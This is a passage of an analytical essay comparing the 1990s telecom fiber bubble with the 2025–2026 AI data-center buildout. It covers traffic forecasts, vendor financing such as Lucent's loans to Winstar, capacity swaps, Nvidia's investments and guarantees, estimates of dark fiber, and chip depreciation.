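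These are memories from ten years later, from people who chose to respond, but the private knowledge they describe agrees with the published estimates. The spurt had also left real evidence for the claim. Traffic had slowed in 1997 partly because equipment makers and local telephone companies couldn't supply enough capacity. When the equipment arrived, carriers installed a great deal of it in 1997 and 1998, and the rush to build seemed to confirm that traffic was still exploding.

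It is harder to say how much of the overbuilding the claim caused. According to Dreazen, more than a dozen companies built expensive networks believing that traffic was growing this fast. Kevin Werbach, a former FCC official, told Dreazen that blaming UUNET was like blaming the man who fired the starting pistol for the deaths of the sprinters. As Crowe's use of the figure shows, builders found it convenient because it let a company argue that no amount of construction by its competitors could create a surplus.

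### What the AI forecasts count

Critics of AI spending see a similar belief behind it. IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025) compares that belief with the faith in explosive internet growth that led carriers to lay fiber across the country. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI* says AI firms are building for what they believe is virtually limitless demand, and cites a JP Morgan projection that companies will build 122 gigawatts of data-center capacity from 2026 to 2030. By contrast, Alderson's *Are we really repeating the telecoms crash with AI datacenters?* blames the telecom crash largely on the traffic claim and finds the fundamentals of AI completely different.

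The two sides often use different kinds of numbers. JP Morgan forecasts construction, measured in gigawatts of electricity that the new buildings could draw. Like UUNET's OC12-miles, those gigawatts measure capacity rather than use, so they are weak evidence of demand. Requests to connect data centers to the power grid are even weaker evidence. A developer can apply to several utilities for one planned data center and build wherever the connection comes first, so adding up the requests counts some projects more than once. The AI companies' orders for computing power are stronger evidence because the companies have agreed to pay for them, but the orders still reflect what the companies expect to need.

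Revenue is closer to what the telecom forecasters should have looked at, though some of it comes from customers spending money their suppliers provided. OpenAI's and Anthropic's own revenue projections seemed extravagant to skeptics in late 2025. Understanding AI's *It still doesn’t look like there’s an AI bubble* reports that an internal OpenAI document projected growth from $13 billion in 2025 to $30 billion in 2026, and that Anthropic expected to go from $4.7 billion to more than $15 billion. These forecasts of sales to customers could be tested within a year.

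Anthropic's revenue projection for 2026 was far too low. The company reports "annualized" revenue, which is the past four weeks' revenue multiplied by 13. That figure was $9 billion at the end of December 2025, $14 billion in February, $19 billion in March and $30 billion in April, according to Evans (2026), who dislikes the method. It can overstate a year's revenue after one unusually good month. But if Anthropic had stopped growing in mid-April, its revenue for the rest of 2026 would still have been more than $21 billion, well above the projection for the full year.

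In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions from the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, though by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd reckons that anyone who allowed six to 18 months for what the leaders promised in six would have done pretty well. Most of these predictions were about what AI can do rather than what people will pay for, but Anthropic also underestimated its own sales. AI company leaders have been much more accurate than the people with a stake in the telecom boom's forecasts, who overstated growth a thousandfold.

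The journalist Derek Thompson had been certain that AI was a bubble because he thought spending was rising faster than revenue could follow. In March 2026 he wrote in *‘Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question.’* that he had lost much of that confidence, because revenue had surged with the popularity of AI agents. These programs, which carry out long tasks on their own, had been released by OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2025. Thompson thought that anyone who felt sure of the outcome might be crazy. The title quotes the investor Paul Kedrosky, whom Thompson had asked to talk him back into his old view. They discussed the argument that the surge might be a "sugar high", with growth slowing sharply once most software engineers had adopted the agents.

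Growth in internet traffic slowed after 1996, and the revenue figures for early 2026 don't rule out a similar slowdown in AI. Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled in about 100 days, which was faster than UUNET ever claimed internet traffic was growing. At that rate, it would have grown from $9 billion to more than $700 billion in a year. The rate therefore had to fall, but the figures could not show when or how far. Even revenue that beats forecasts may not cover the cost of building. Thompson cites a projection of more than $700 billion in private spending on AI in 2026 alone.

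Revenue is also an imperfect measure of use, because falling prices can hold revenue down while use grows. But extra use helps someone who must pay for a data center only if it brings in money.

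## Supplier loans, capacity swaps and debt, then and now

In the late 1990s, some telecom companies helped pay for their own sales. Equipment makers lent carriers money to buy equipment, and carriers sold each other network capacity in matching deals. Critics of AI spending worry about "circular financing", in which money from a supplier or investor returns to it or its partners as purchases. The telecom deals are a better precedent for this than WorldCom's fraud, which required only false entries in the company's own ledger. A supplier's loan is a real contract with another company, and the accounting for it may be legal.

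### Lucent's loans to Winstar

In vendor financing, a supplier lends to or invests in a customer, which then buys the supplier's products. *Wall Street's AI Borrowing Binge Looks Like the Telecom Boom* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that the equipment makers Lucent and Nortel both lent to carriers this way. The supplier's cash goes out as a loan and comes back as payment, and the supplier records both a sale and a debt owed to it. The sale is as good as any other if the customer repays the loan, but if the customer fails, the supplier has in effect given the equipment away.

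Winstar, which sold phone and internet service to businesses, had revenue of about $446 million in 1999. In October 1998 Lucent had given it a $2 billion credit line, secured by nearly everything Winstar owned. In return, Winstar had to buy 65% of its network equipment and services from Lucent in the first year and 70% after that, or pay a surcharge. *In re: Winstar Communications* (Sloviter, 2009), a federal appeals court opinion, describes the arrangement. Lucent agreed to build the network but lacked some of the skills, so it hired a Winstar subsidiary to do the work. Lucent was therefore lending Winstar money to buy from Lucent, and also paying Winstar's subsidiary to build the network Winstar was buying.

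The arrangement worked at first. In May 2000 Winstar repaid the $1.2 billion it owed, using a new bank loan and money raised from shares and bonds, so outside investors took over Lucent's risk. But Lucent wanted to keep its customer, so at the same time it opened a second credit line of up to $1 billion for Winstar. If the debt passed $500 million, Lucent could demand that Winstar refinance it elsewhere.

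Lucent also wanted good quarterly results. The bankruptcy court found that Winstar's purchases from Lucent in the last month of a quarter averaged eight times those in other months. Some of the goods never left Lucent's warehouse. In September 2000, as Lucent's financial year was ending, its managers pressed Winstar for one more large order, although they knew that Winstar's executives were "vehement that they are out of money". Lucent first proposed $25 million of software, but within nine days the order had grown to $135 million at list price. Less than $20 million of that software was of any value to Winstar. Lucent promised Winstar credits that were dated after the quarter ended but would arrive before the bill was due. Lucent was in substance paying for the purchase itself, yet it booked nearly the whole amount as revenue. It later conceded that this accounting was improper and paid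 a fine.

The purchases pushed Winstar's debt past $500 million. Lucent held off on demanding that Winstar refinance while it raised more money, because the demand would have alerted everyone to Winstar's condition. Siemens, a rival equipment maker, agreed to lend Winstar $200 million. Winstar received the loan on December 7 and wired $188.2 million to Lucent that day. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, weeks after Lucent had refused to pay a Winstar subsidiary about $62 million for work on the network.

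The bankruptcy court put Lucent's claim of nearly $1 billion against Winstar behind those of the other creditors. Lucent also had to return the $188.2 million Winstar had paid it. A bankruptcy trustee can normally recover only payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing, but the limit is a year if the creditor was an "insider". Lucent argued that it had only driven a hard bargain, and that Winstar had won concessions too. The appeals court disagreed, saying that a supplier able to make its customer buy things it didn't need was not dealing at arm's length.

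Winstar was one of many customers that stopped buying. Tunguz, an investor who has compared Lucent with Nvidia, puts Lucent's revenue at $37.9 billion in 1999 and $11.8 billion in 2002. Some of that 69% fall came from Lucent spinning off parts of its business.

### Capacity swaps

Carriers could also report sales without anyone lending money. In a capacity swap, two carriers exchange the right to use parts of their networks, and each can report the capacity it provides as a sale. Suppose each sells the other 20 years of capacity for $100 million, so the payments cancel out. If each counts the full price as revenue immediately but records the capacity it bought as an asset and spreads the cost over 20 years, it reports $100 million in sales and $5 million in costs in the first year.

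A swap can be sensible, since a carrier with spare capacity under the Atlantic may need a route across Texas. But two carriers can also exchange unused capacity that neither needs, and the deal will look much the same in their accounts.

Global Crossing, which owned undersea cables, and Qwest, which had a fiber network across the United States, both relied on swaps as ordinary sales weakened. Global Crossing promoted a figure called "cash revenue" that included the whole price of a swap, even where its formal accounts spread the revenue over many years. Qwest recorded the revenue from many of its sales immediately. In July 2002 it announced that it had accounted for swaps wrongly and would restate its earnings, according to *WorldCom*, a report for Congress (Lyke and Jickling, 2002). The Securities and Exchange Commission later charged Qwest with improperly recording more than $3.8 billion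 of revenue, much of it from one-time sales of capacity and equipment.

When a swap partner failed, the other carrier had no unpaid loan to write off, but it lost a partner for the next quarter's swap, and the capacity it had recorded as an asset was worth little in a glut.

### Borrowing against growth

Bonds and bank loans brought in far more money than swaps or suppliers did. US telecom companies issued more than $500 billion of bonds between 1996 and 2001, according to Quartz. This cash came from outside the industry, and builders spent most of it on cables, switches and wireless towers. The companies accurately recorded the new assets and the matching debt, but they owed interest whether or not the networks attracted traffic.

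Global Crossing owed $12.4 billion when it filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, and WorldCom owed more than three times as much when it filed that July. WorldCom's bondholders got back 35.7 cents on the dollar, in bonds and shares of the reorganized company. Bond investors across the industry recovered just over 20 cents, so lenders to carriers with honest accounts could fare as badly as those WorldCom had deceived.

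### What Nvidia has promised its customers

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, is now in Lucent's position. It spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to October 25, 2026, almost 12 times as much as in the same months of 2025 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months*). It has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. It also owns 10% of CoreWeave, which buys Nvidia's chips and rents out their computing power (Uberti, Mollica and Galkina, 2026, *Nvidia Is the Central Bank to AI's Circular Economy*).

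In a hypothetical example, a chip maker invests $10 in a customer, which spends all of it on chips that cost $3 to make.

| Illustration: running totals for the chip maker | Cash | Profit | Recorded value of stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker invests in the customer | −$10 | $0 | $10 |
| Maker pays to produce the chips | −$13 | $0 | $10 |
| Customer buys the chips | −$3 | $7 | $10 |
| If the customer later fails | −$3 | −$3 | $0 |

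Before any failure, the maker has reported $7 of gross profit, is $3 poorer in cash and holds a stake of uncertain value. Nothing in these accounts is false. The stake could end up worth $50, and the customer might have bought the chips anyway with someone else's money. But unlike profit from an ordinary sale, the $7 depends on the customer's future. High margins make such deals tempting, because the maker can report $10 of sales while spending only $3 of cash.

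Companies often announce much larger sums than they pay. In September 2025 Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. By February 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was calling the figure "never a commitment", according to The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (2026). Nvidia instead took a $30 billion stake, Tech Times reported in *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026).

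Guarantees followed a similar course. In July 2026 The News International put Nvidia's reported backing for an OpenAI data-center lease at $250 billion. The guarantees Nvidia signed in August, for a campus in Ohio, are capped at $105 billion. Jon Peddie Research quotes Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, on the terms. OpenAI will lease the buildings for 20 years and, with limited exceptions, fill them with Nvidia equipment, while Nvidia supports the payments for land, power and buildings. The guarantees take effect in phases, and Nvidia expects the first in its fiscal 2029, which begins in early 2028. They are binding but conditional, so they may never cost Nvidia anything.

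A guarantee is in one way more attractive to a supplier than a loan, because someone else provides the cash and the supplier pays only if the customer defaults. But the supplier would then also lose its sales to that customer. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that Nvidia is "double exposed", since a downturn would reduce both its chip sales and the value of its investments.

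Nvidia rejected the comparison with the telecom era in a seven-page memo to analysts in November 2025. It denied using vendor financing, according to Yahoo Finance's *Nvidia Says It Isn't Using 'Circular Financing' Schemes*, which adds that the short sellers Jim Chanos and Michael Burry were unconvinced. Nvidia also gave reasons why it was unlike WorldCom, Lucent and Enron, Reuters reported in *Nvidia Issues Memo Rebutting Skeptical Analyst*. The memo was a response to a Substack essay that used an AI analysis of Nvidia's public accounts to claim that unsold inventory was piling up and customers couldn't pay. That analysis is much weaker evidence than the orders and testimony in the Winstar case.

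Nvidia had the stronger argument on fraud, but its denial of vendor financing has become harder to defend. In the nine months before the memo, it spent $4.95 billion on other companies' shares, less than a tenth of its sales in the latest quarter. A year later, the figure was half of a quarter's sales, and quarterly sales had doubled. Not all of the money went to customers, but enough did to count as vendor financing in the ordinary sense.

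Nvidia could survive losses that would have crippled Lucent. It spent $61.2 billion buying back shares in the same nine months of 2026, and its quarterly revenue reached $115.8 billion. Kress also described suppliers "working feverishly to build more", which suggests that Nvidia is not stuck with unsold goods.

### AMD, Oracle, CoreWeave and the separate companies

In October 2025, AMD, Nvidia's main rival, granted OpenAI warrants, or rights to buy, for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the warrants in stages as it installs up to six gigawatts of AMD's chips and as AMD's share price reaches set levels. The warrants work like a rebate that AMD's existing shareholders pay for, because new shares dilute theirs. AMD lends OpenAI no money, so if OpenAI failed, AMD would lose future orders but have no loan to write off.

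Oracle and CoreWeave have customer contracts but must find the money to fulfill them. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years. That averages $60 billion a year, twice the revenue OpenAI then projected for 2026. Oracle has to build and equip the data centers first, and can record revenue only as it delivers the computing. CoreWeave had contracts with OpenAI worth up to $22.4 billion by September 2025. That month Nvidia, already a CoreWeave supplier and shareholder, agreed to buy through April 2032 any capacity CoreWeave could not sell, in a deal initially worth $6.3 billion.

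Large technology companies also build data centers through separate companies. A developer or investment fund sets up a company that borrows the money and owns the data center, and the technology company leases it. Lenders rely on the tenant's promise to pay rent, but the loan does not appear among the tenant's debts. If the lease is short, the tenant may also guarantee that the building or chips will be worth a minimum amount when it leaves. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026), citing Fortune, gives the example of a $28 billion guarantee by Meta.

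The Federal Reserve added up such promises in a November 2026 report, described in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). It found that Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle together had more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet started. They had over $2 trillion more in guarantees and in contracts that require payment whether or not the buyer uses what it ordered. These are maximum amounts, many due years from now, and the Fed cautions against comparing them directly with debt. The seven companies' recorded debt was on course to pass $800 billion by the end of the year.

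### Whether the borrowers are stronger

The hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-center owners, used to pay for construction from their own earnings. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) puts the capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle at more than $400 billion in 2025 and projects more than $800 billion for 2026. The 2025 spending was roughly 70% of the $577 billion in operating cash flow that Bank of America, cited by Quartz, expected them to generate that year. In 2026, spending would exceed their operating cash flow for the first time, so they could not cover all of it from operations even if they paid no dividends and bought back no shares.

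Borrowing has risen to match. Lichtenberg reports that companies issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing in the first ten months of 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. US telecom companies took six years to issue their $500 billion of bonds, though prices have nearly doubled since then.

Several prominent critics regard the lending as reckless. The investor Paul Kedrosky has argued that data centers combine a technology boom with a property boom and loose credit. Benzinga's *'Who Are These Lunatics?'* (2026) quotes Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, who asked in June 2026, "Who are these lunatics who are lending money to the data centers?" He thinks lenders base loan terms on the stories that excite shareholders, when they should look at the cash a borrower brings in now.

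Damodaran has also warned that an AI crash could hurt more than the dot-com bust, because AI needs huge physical investments and much of the money is borrowed (The Decoder, *NYU finance professor Damodaran warns an AI crash could hit harder*). This contrast holds for the internet start-ups of the 1990s, which mostly raised money by selling shares, but it leaves out the telecom carriers, which in the same years borrowed hundreds of billions of dollars for physical networks and defaulted. Their bondholders' losses give some idea of what a crash in debt-funded building can cost.

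The usual reply is that the largest AI builders are much safer borrowers than the carriers were. Econbrowser's *Imagine* (2026) rejects the analogy with 2000 partly because most of the big technology firms had enough retained earnings to pay for their own investment. Quartz's figures support this. Bank of America expected the five hyperscalers' debts to reach $433 billion in 2025, or about nine months of their operating cash flow. Even after heavy borrowing, some will owe only 0.4 to 0.7 times a year's earnings, compared with just under three times for the average US company with a good credit rating. If demand fell short, Alphabet's and Meta's shareholders would lose money well before their lenders did.

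The reply was stronger in 2025 than it is now. According to Fan (2026), in *美联储重磅报告* ("Major Fed report"), the Fed's report also says that strong cash flow limited the hyperscalers' need to borrow only until this year. The reply also hardly applies to Oracle, which is usually included in the group's totals. In the quarter to August 31, 2026, Oracle spent $28.5 billion on capital projects, its operations covered about 81% of that, and its long-term debt reached $117.7 billion. Bank of America expected Oracle's spending to exceed its operating cash until 2029. Thoelcke names Oracle and CoreWeave as the companies whose finances most resemble the carriers'. CoreWeave has $87 billion of liabilities and $4 billion of equity, so a fall of less than 5% in the value of its assets would leave it owing more than it owns.

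OpenAI is a weak borrower too. Nvidia guaranteed payments for the Ohio campus, presumably because OpenAI's own promise was not enough. OpenAI's commitments matter to companies with much better credit, because Oracle is borrowing to build for it and Nvidia has promised to support OpenAI's rent.

Some lenders to weaker companies can turn to a hyperscaler as guarantor if the borrower fails. But each guarantee returns part of the risk to a company whose low debt was supposed to be reassuring. Chip makers often guarantee a minimum resale value for chips that smaller firms pledge as collateral, and their resale value depends on how quickly the chips become outdated. The Fed concluded that the large companies could be far more exposed to a downturn than their recorded debts suggest.

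Other investors, including life insurers, high-yield bond funds and private lenders, hold the riskier parts of the data-center debt. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-center developers, utilities and the funds that lend to them. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned in November that selloffs could be worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides". A June report from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, had already described how a bust might begin (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Disappointing returns could lead lenders to withdraw suddenly, and companies that now depend on borrowing would have to stop building.

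## Why the fiber stood unused, and whether data centers could

Lenders lost so much in the telecom bust because the networks they had financed earned so little. How much data a strand of optical fiber can carry depends on the equipment at its ends. A network's capacity is the number of lit strands, times the number of wavelengths of light on each strand, times the bits per second on each wavelength. All three numbers rose together in the late 1990s.

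### How the capacity multiplied

Wavelength-division multiplexing did the most to multiply capacity. Lasers of slightly different colors share a strand, and filters at the far end separate them. According to Alderson, the best equipment carried four to eight wavelengths per strand in 1995 and 128 in 2000. Carriers were also raising the speed of each wavelength from 2.5 gigabits (billion bits) per second to 10.

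A strand with eight wavelengths at the older speed carries 20 gigabits per second. With 80 wavelengths at 10 gigabits each, it carries 800, or 40 times as much. Laser Focus World compared the 800 gigabits with Odlyzko's estimate that all US internet backbone traffic averaged about 300 gigabits per second in late 2002. That traffic would have filled less than half of one strand. Some cables held 432 strands and, fully equipped, could each carry about 346,000 gigabits per second, more than 1,000 times the average US traffic.

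No carrier could have relied on a single cable, because the traffic was going to different places. Laying some strands before they were needed also made sense. Building a network in Seattle cost $1 million a mile or more, according to The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002), and fiber itself is a small part of such costs. A carrier that has paid to dig a trench may as well lay extra strands and a few empty conduits, the pipes that hold cables. It can put off buying the expensive electronics until customers appear.

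Some 40 companies had internet backbones, many running side by side between the same cities, and each kept its own reserve capacity. This duplication could ruin even a company with a sound demand forecast. Odlyzko, whom lawyers consulted after the crash, described how this happened to Global Crossing in a 2023 NANOG mailing-list discussion, *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*. The company had expected demand to double each year, which was about right. But it had also assumed that rivals would struggle to get undersea fiber, cable-laying ships and permits. Rivals did get them, and many entered the market because they believed traffic was growing much faster than Global Crossing expected.

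### What the idle-fiber figures counted

Articles about AI often repeat that only 2.7% of the fiber was in use in 2002, or that 85% to 95% of it was still dark four years after the crash. The 2.7% figure comes from Dreazen, who credited the research firm TeleGeography and described it as a share of installed fiber. Fierce Network's *Will data centers follow fiber as the new tech ‘glut’?* applies it only to fiber laid in the previous few years.

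The 2.7% figure was probably a share of potential capacity, meaning what the fiber could carry if every strand had a full set of equipment, rather than a share of strands. TeleGeography also estimated that 10% of fibers carried traffic and that carriers had lit only 10% of the channels on those fibers, which works out to 1% of potential capacity. The firm's estimates of lit potential capacity were 1.3% for links into Chicago and 1.8% for Europe, and 2.7% is much closer to these than to the 10% of fibers carrying traffic. Better lasers would lower the percentage by raising potential capacity, even if nobody laid more cable.

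*Everyone's wondering if, and when, the AI bubble will pop* (Smith, 2025) gives the second figure without a source. Fortune first drafted the article with the help of generative AI. The figure may come from an estimate by Shing Yin, an analyst at RHK, that traffic in late 2002 used 5% to 15% of carriers' equipped backbone capacity. That leaves 85% to 95% unused, but this was spare capacity on working links, not dark fiber. Like Yin's estimate, other versions of the figure are too early to describe conditions four years after the crash. Deseret News reported in June 2001 that only 5% of fiber in the ground was active, and ISE Magazine's *The Perils of Irrational Exuberance* dates an estimate of 95% dark fiber to the same year.

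Counts of lit strands gave much higher figures. Channel Futures (2001) reported a study by the consultancy TeleChoice of 22 major routes, which averaged 690 fibers each, about 150 of them lit. Hardy (2002), in *Is too much fiber not enough?*, traced how readers had confused Merrill Lynch's estimate of strands with its estimate of traffic. VoIP and ENUM (2007) quoted an Insight Research study of 13 long-haul carriers.

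| Share in use | Estimated by | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | Merrill Lynch, 2001 | Strands lit by US carriers |
| 22% | TeleChoice, 2001 | Strands lit on 22 major routes |
| 7–8% | Insight Research, 2001 | Capacity of 13 long-haul carriers |
| 3% | Merrill Lynch, 2001 | Average traffic against active US capacity |
| 10.7% | Merrill Lynch, 2002 | The same, by a revised method |
| 5–15% | RHK, 2002 | Traffic against equipped internet backbone capacity |
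| 2.7% | TeleGeography, 2002 | Probably lit share of potential capacity |

Even a healthy network leaves most of its capacity unused on average, because carriers build for the busiest moments and keep spare links in case of failures. Merrill Lynch put the historical average use at 15%, so its figure of 10.7% meant that use was about 29% below normal. OFS Fitel, which made fiber, predicted a shortage by the winter of 2002. It reasoned that data traffic peaked at ten times its average, which would require 107% of capacity. Merrill Lynch thought peaks were only five or six times the average, which would leave more than a third of capacity free at the busiest times.

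### Prices, suppliers and the fiber itself

Falling prices showed that Merrill Lynch was right. According to *Bandwidth Price Plunge Nearing End?* (Mark, 2002), a 155-megabit circuit between New York and Los Angeles cost $1.8 million a year in 2000 and less than $150,000 in early 2002. On major routes in the United States and Europe, prices had fallen about 70% a year for three years. Traffic was doubling each year, but a carrier that sold twice as much capacity at 30% of the old price would take in only 60% of its previous revenue. Carriers could therefore be right that the internet was booming and still go broke. Stephan Beckert of TeleGeography said that "short-term costs" and "the fear of bankruptcy court" were setting prices.

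Carriers with unused fiber had little reason to buy more, and many couldn't afford the electronics needed to use what they owned. Shares of Corning, the largest fiber maker, fell from nearly $100 in 2000 to about $1 in 2002. Ciena sold equipment that put many wavelengths of light on one strand of fiber. Its revenue fell 82%, from $1.6 billion in fiscal 2001 to $283.1 million in 2003 (Ciena, 2004), and was still below $300 million in 2004.

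Some of the surplus fiber certainly did get used. Techdirt's *Expensive Dark Fiber Becoming Cheap Lit Fiber* (2006) described companies buying dark fiber cheaply and a glut that was starting to shrink, and Sharp (2026), in *The Ghosts of Bubbles Past*, writes that much of what Global Crossing built is still in use. Many people now go further and say that all the fiber eventually found a use. TechFinitive's *The infrastructure nobody wanted is the infrastructure everyone uses* says the surplus was carrying Netflix, Zoom and corporate cloud traffic a decade later.

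Odlyzko has a different impression, which is that carriers never lit much of the fiber laid around 2000 because better fiber came on the market. Carriers had commonly buried four conduits and filled one, and in at least some cases they later put the newer fiber through the empty ones. He stressed that this was only an impression and asked the network engineers on the list for data, but they had only anecdotes. One knew of a city abandoning its old fiber for better fiber, while another said most of the long-distance fiber was a standard type that should still work.

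Working fiber may still not be worth lighting. In 2002, Broadwing's head of network planning told Hardy that he expected new technology to move him to new strands long before he had used all the wavelengths on the old ones. Communications of the ACM later described miles of cable from the 1990s boom that nobody had ever connected, even as companies laid new fiber. Nobody seems to have a national count, so the claim that all the fiber was eventually used is unsupported, and Odlyzko's account fits the way carriers chose equipment. The routes and conduits kept their usefulness better than the fiber itself, and most of the benefit went to whoever bought them out of bankruptcy.

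### Whether AI capacity is idle or short

AI companies in the United States have had more demand than their computing power could meet. Alderson wrote in 2025 that a large cloud company had told him its free users were getting errors at peak times, and in May 2026 Fortune reported that Anthropic was renting Elon Musk's data center to cope with its growth. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that his problem was a lack of buildings with power, and that he could end up with chips he couldn't plug in. Those chips would sit idle as the unused fiber did, but because of a shortage of electricity rather than a shortage of customers.

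Scarce power also slows the overbuilding of data centers, a constraint the carriers did not face. Global Crossing's experience is a reason not to rely on that constraint, because the company expected scarcity to keep competitors out and it did not.

Data centers can stand empty. Fierce Network reported in 2025 that China was using only about 20% to 30% of its AI computing capacity, that local governments had canceled more than 100 projects in 18 months, and that the country had set up a national cloud service to sell the excess. In the US, the investor Alex Davis warned in a letter quoted by Fortune (2025) of a "significant financing crisis" as early as 2027 or 2028 in speculative data centers, which are built without a tenant. A shortage at Anthropic doesn't help the owner of a building in the wrong place. Similarly, the glut of fiber between cities in 2002 didn't help homes still waiting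 for a fast connection.

Chip rents should give an early warning, as bandwidth prices did, but they are harder to interpret because they fall when a shortage eases or a better chip arrives, as well as when customers disappear. In October 2024, the entrepreneur Eugene Cheah wrote that Nvidia's H100 chips, which had rented for $8 an hour in 2023, were available for less than $2, and declared that the bubble had burst. Spending on data centers then rose for two more years.

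### Whether efficiency could strand data centers

Mark Cuban, the billionaire investor, thinks data centers could sit unused, as the fiber did, even if the demand forecasts are right. On a podcast in July 2026, Fan reported, he predicted that many American data centers would end up as pickleball courts if AI models and data centers kept getting more efficient. He agrees with companies like Meta and Alphabet that people will use more AI, but he expects breakthroughs to greatly reduce the equipment each use needs.

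Alderson thinks the resemblance fails here. By his figures, annual gains in chip performance per watt have slowed from 69% to 44%, while the power each chip draws has risen from 300 watts in 2017 to 1,000 or more in 2024. A new chip is therefore only somewhat better than last year's, and the old one keeps its value for longer. In the telecom networks, by contrast, he says technology left 95% of the fiber "permanently dark". That overstates the evidence, because the 95% estimates date from 2001 and 2002 and can't show that the fiber stayed dark.

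His figures are also less reassuring than he suggests. If work per watt improves by 44% a year, a new chip does three times as much work per watt as one that is three years old. An owner with a fixed supply of electricity may then earn more by replacing old chips that still work, so scarce power can shorten the time a chip stays in use.

More importantly, hardware is only part of the gain. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, while bandwidth prices fell a little over threefold a year in the telecom bust. If customers wanted only what last year's models could do, a small part of today's data centers would soon be enough.

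So far customers have wanted more computing. Alderson cites Anthropic research showing that basic agents use four times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) as a chat, and groups of agents use 15 times as many. Buyers also move to better models, whose prices don't fall the way the cost of matching an old benchmark score does. Demand also held up after a scare in 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek matched OpenAI's performance with far fewer resources. Microsoft slowed or paused several projects that April, but OpenAI took over some of the capacity, and a year later Anthropic was looking for more.

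The clearest difference from 2002 is customer spending. Carriers' revenue shrank as bandwidth got cheaper, whereas Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled in early 2026 even as AI got cheaper. Cuban could still be right later, because use has to keep growing at least as fast as the work each chip can do. A two-year pause in that growth would hurt a data center's owner much more than it would have hurt a cable's owner.

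### How long a chip earns money

Engineers specified fiber to last 25 or 30 years, though Richard Mack, a market researcher, told Hardy that a carrier might use it for only 10 or 15 before laying something newer. Analysts expect most AI processors to last three to five years, IEEE ComSoc reports. Many data-center owners assume about six in their accounts, which greatly affects reported profit.

Suppose a company buys $60 billion of chips that bring in $15 billion a year after all costs except depreciation. If it spreads the cost of the chips over three years, depreciation is $20 billion a year and the company reports a yearly loss of $5 billion. If it spreads the cost over six years, depreciation is $10 billion a year and it reports a yearly profit of $5 billion, though its cash flow is the same. If the chips turn out to be worthless after three years, the company that chose six still has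 $30 billion of them on its books and must write that off at once. Fast growth can hide the problem for a while, because each year's new purchases bring more depreciation that the company can put off.

Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, made this charge on X in November 2025. He argued that Nvidia releases new chips every two or three years, so the hyperscalers should not have lengthened the useful lives they assumed for their equipment. He called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, and that by 2028 Oracle would overstate its earnings by 26.9% and Meta by 20.8%.

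Nvidia replied in the same memo that denied it used vendor financing. It wrote that customers depreciate chips over four to six years because of how long they really last, and that its A100, released in 2020, was still in heavy use. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said that his company's A100s were fully booked, and that when a contract for a batch of H100s ended, it rented them out again at 95% of the original price. Both companies need the longer estimates to be right. Still, a five-year-old chip with a paying customer is evidence against a life of two or three years, at least during a shortage. It is weak evidence of what the same chip would earn in a glut, when owners would run only the chips that earned enough to cover their electricity.

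Amazon and Meta disagree about how long servers last. In January 2025 Amazon cut the useful life of some of its servers and networking equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. That same month Meta lengthened the useful life of most of its servers to five and a half years, which it expected to reduce that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion.

Burry's word "fraud" goes too far on this evidence. Companies are right to capitalize chips, which last for years, and they publish the useful life they have chosen. Anyone who thinks six years is too long can recalculate profit using three, as Burry did. WorldCom capitalized fees that bought nothing lasting and hid the entries from its auditors. An optimistic estimate can mislead investors about profit just as badly, but it is comparable to WorldCom's conduct only if managers know the chips will fail sooner and conceal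 it.

### What a bust would leave

Carriers spent most of their construction money on digging and permission to dig, and the fiber could sit unused for ten years and still carry traffic. AI builders spend most of theirs on chips, the part of a data center that ages fastest. Jensen Huang told analysts in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt data center cost $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion went to Nvidia. If demand came five years late, most of the chips would be near or past the end of their useful lives.

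The buildings, cooling systems and grid connections would last longer than the chips, and they are AI's closest equivalent to empty conduits. Fierce Network notes that Bitcoin miners are already reusing their sites by renting them out for other computing, and that their great advantage is better access to electricity. But Nvidia's B200 chips need liquid cooling, so most buildings designed for air cooling would need a complete refit, and a data center far from other customers might be worth little more than its power connection.
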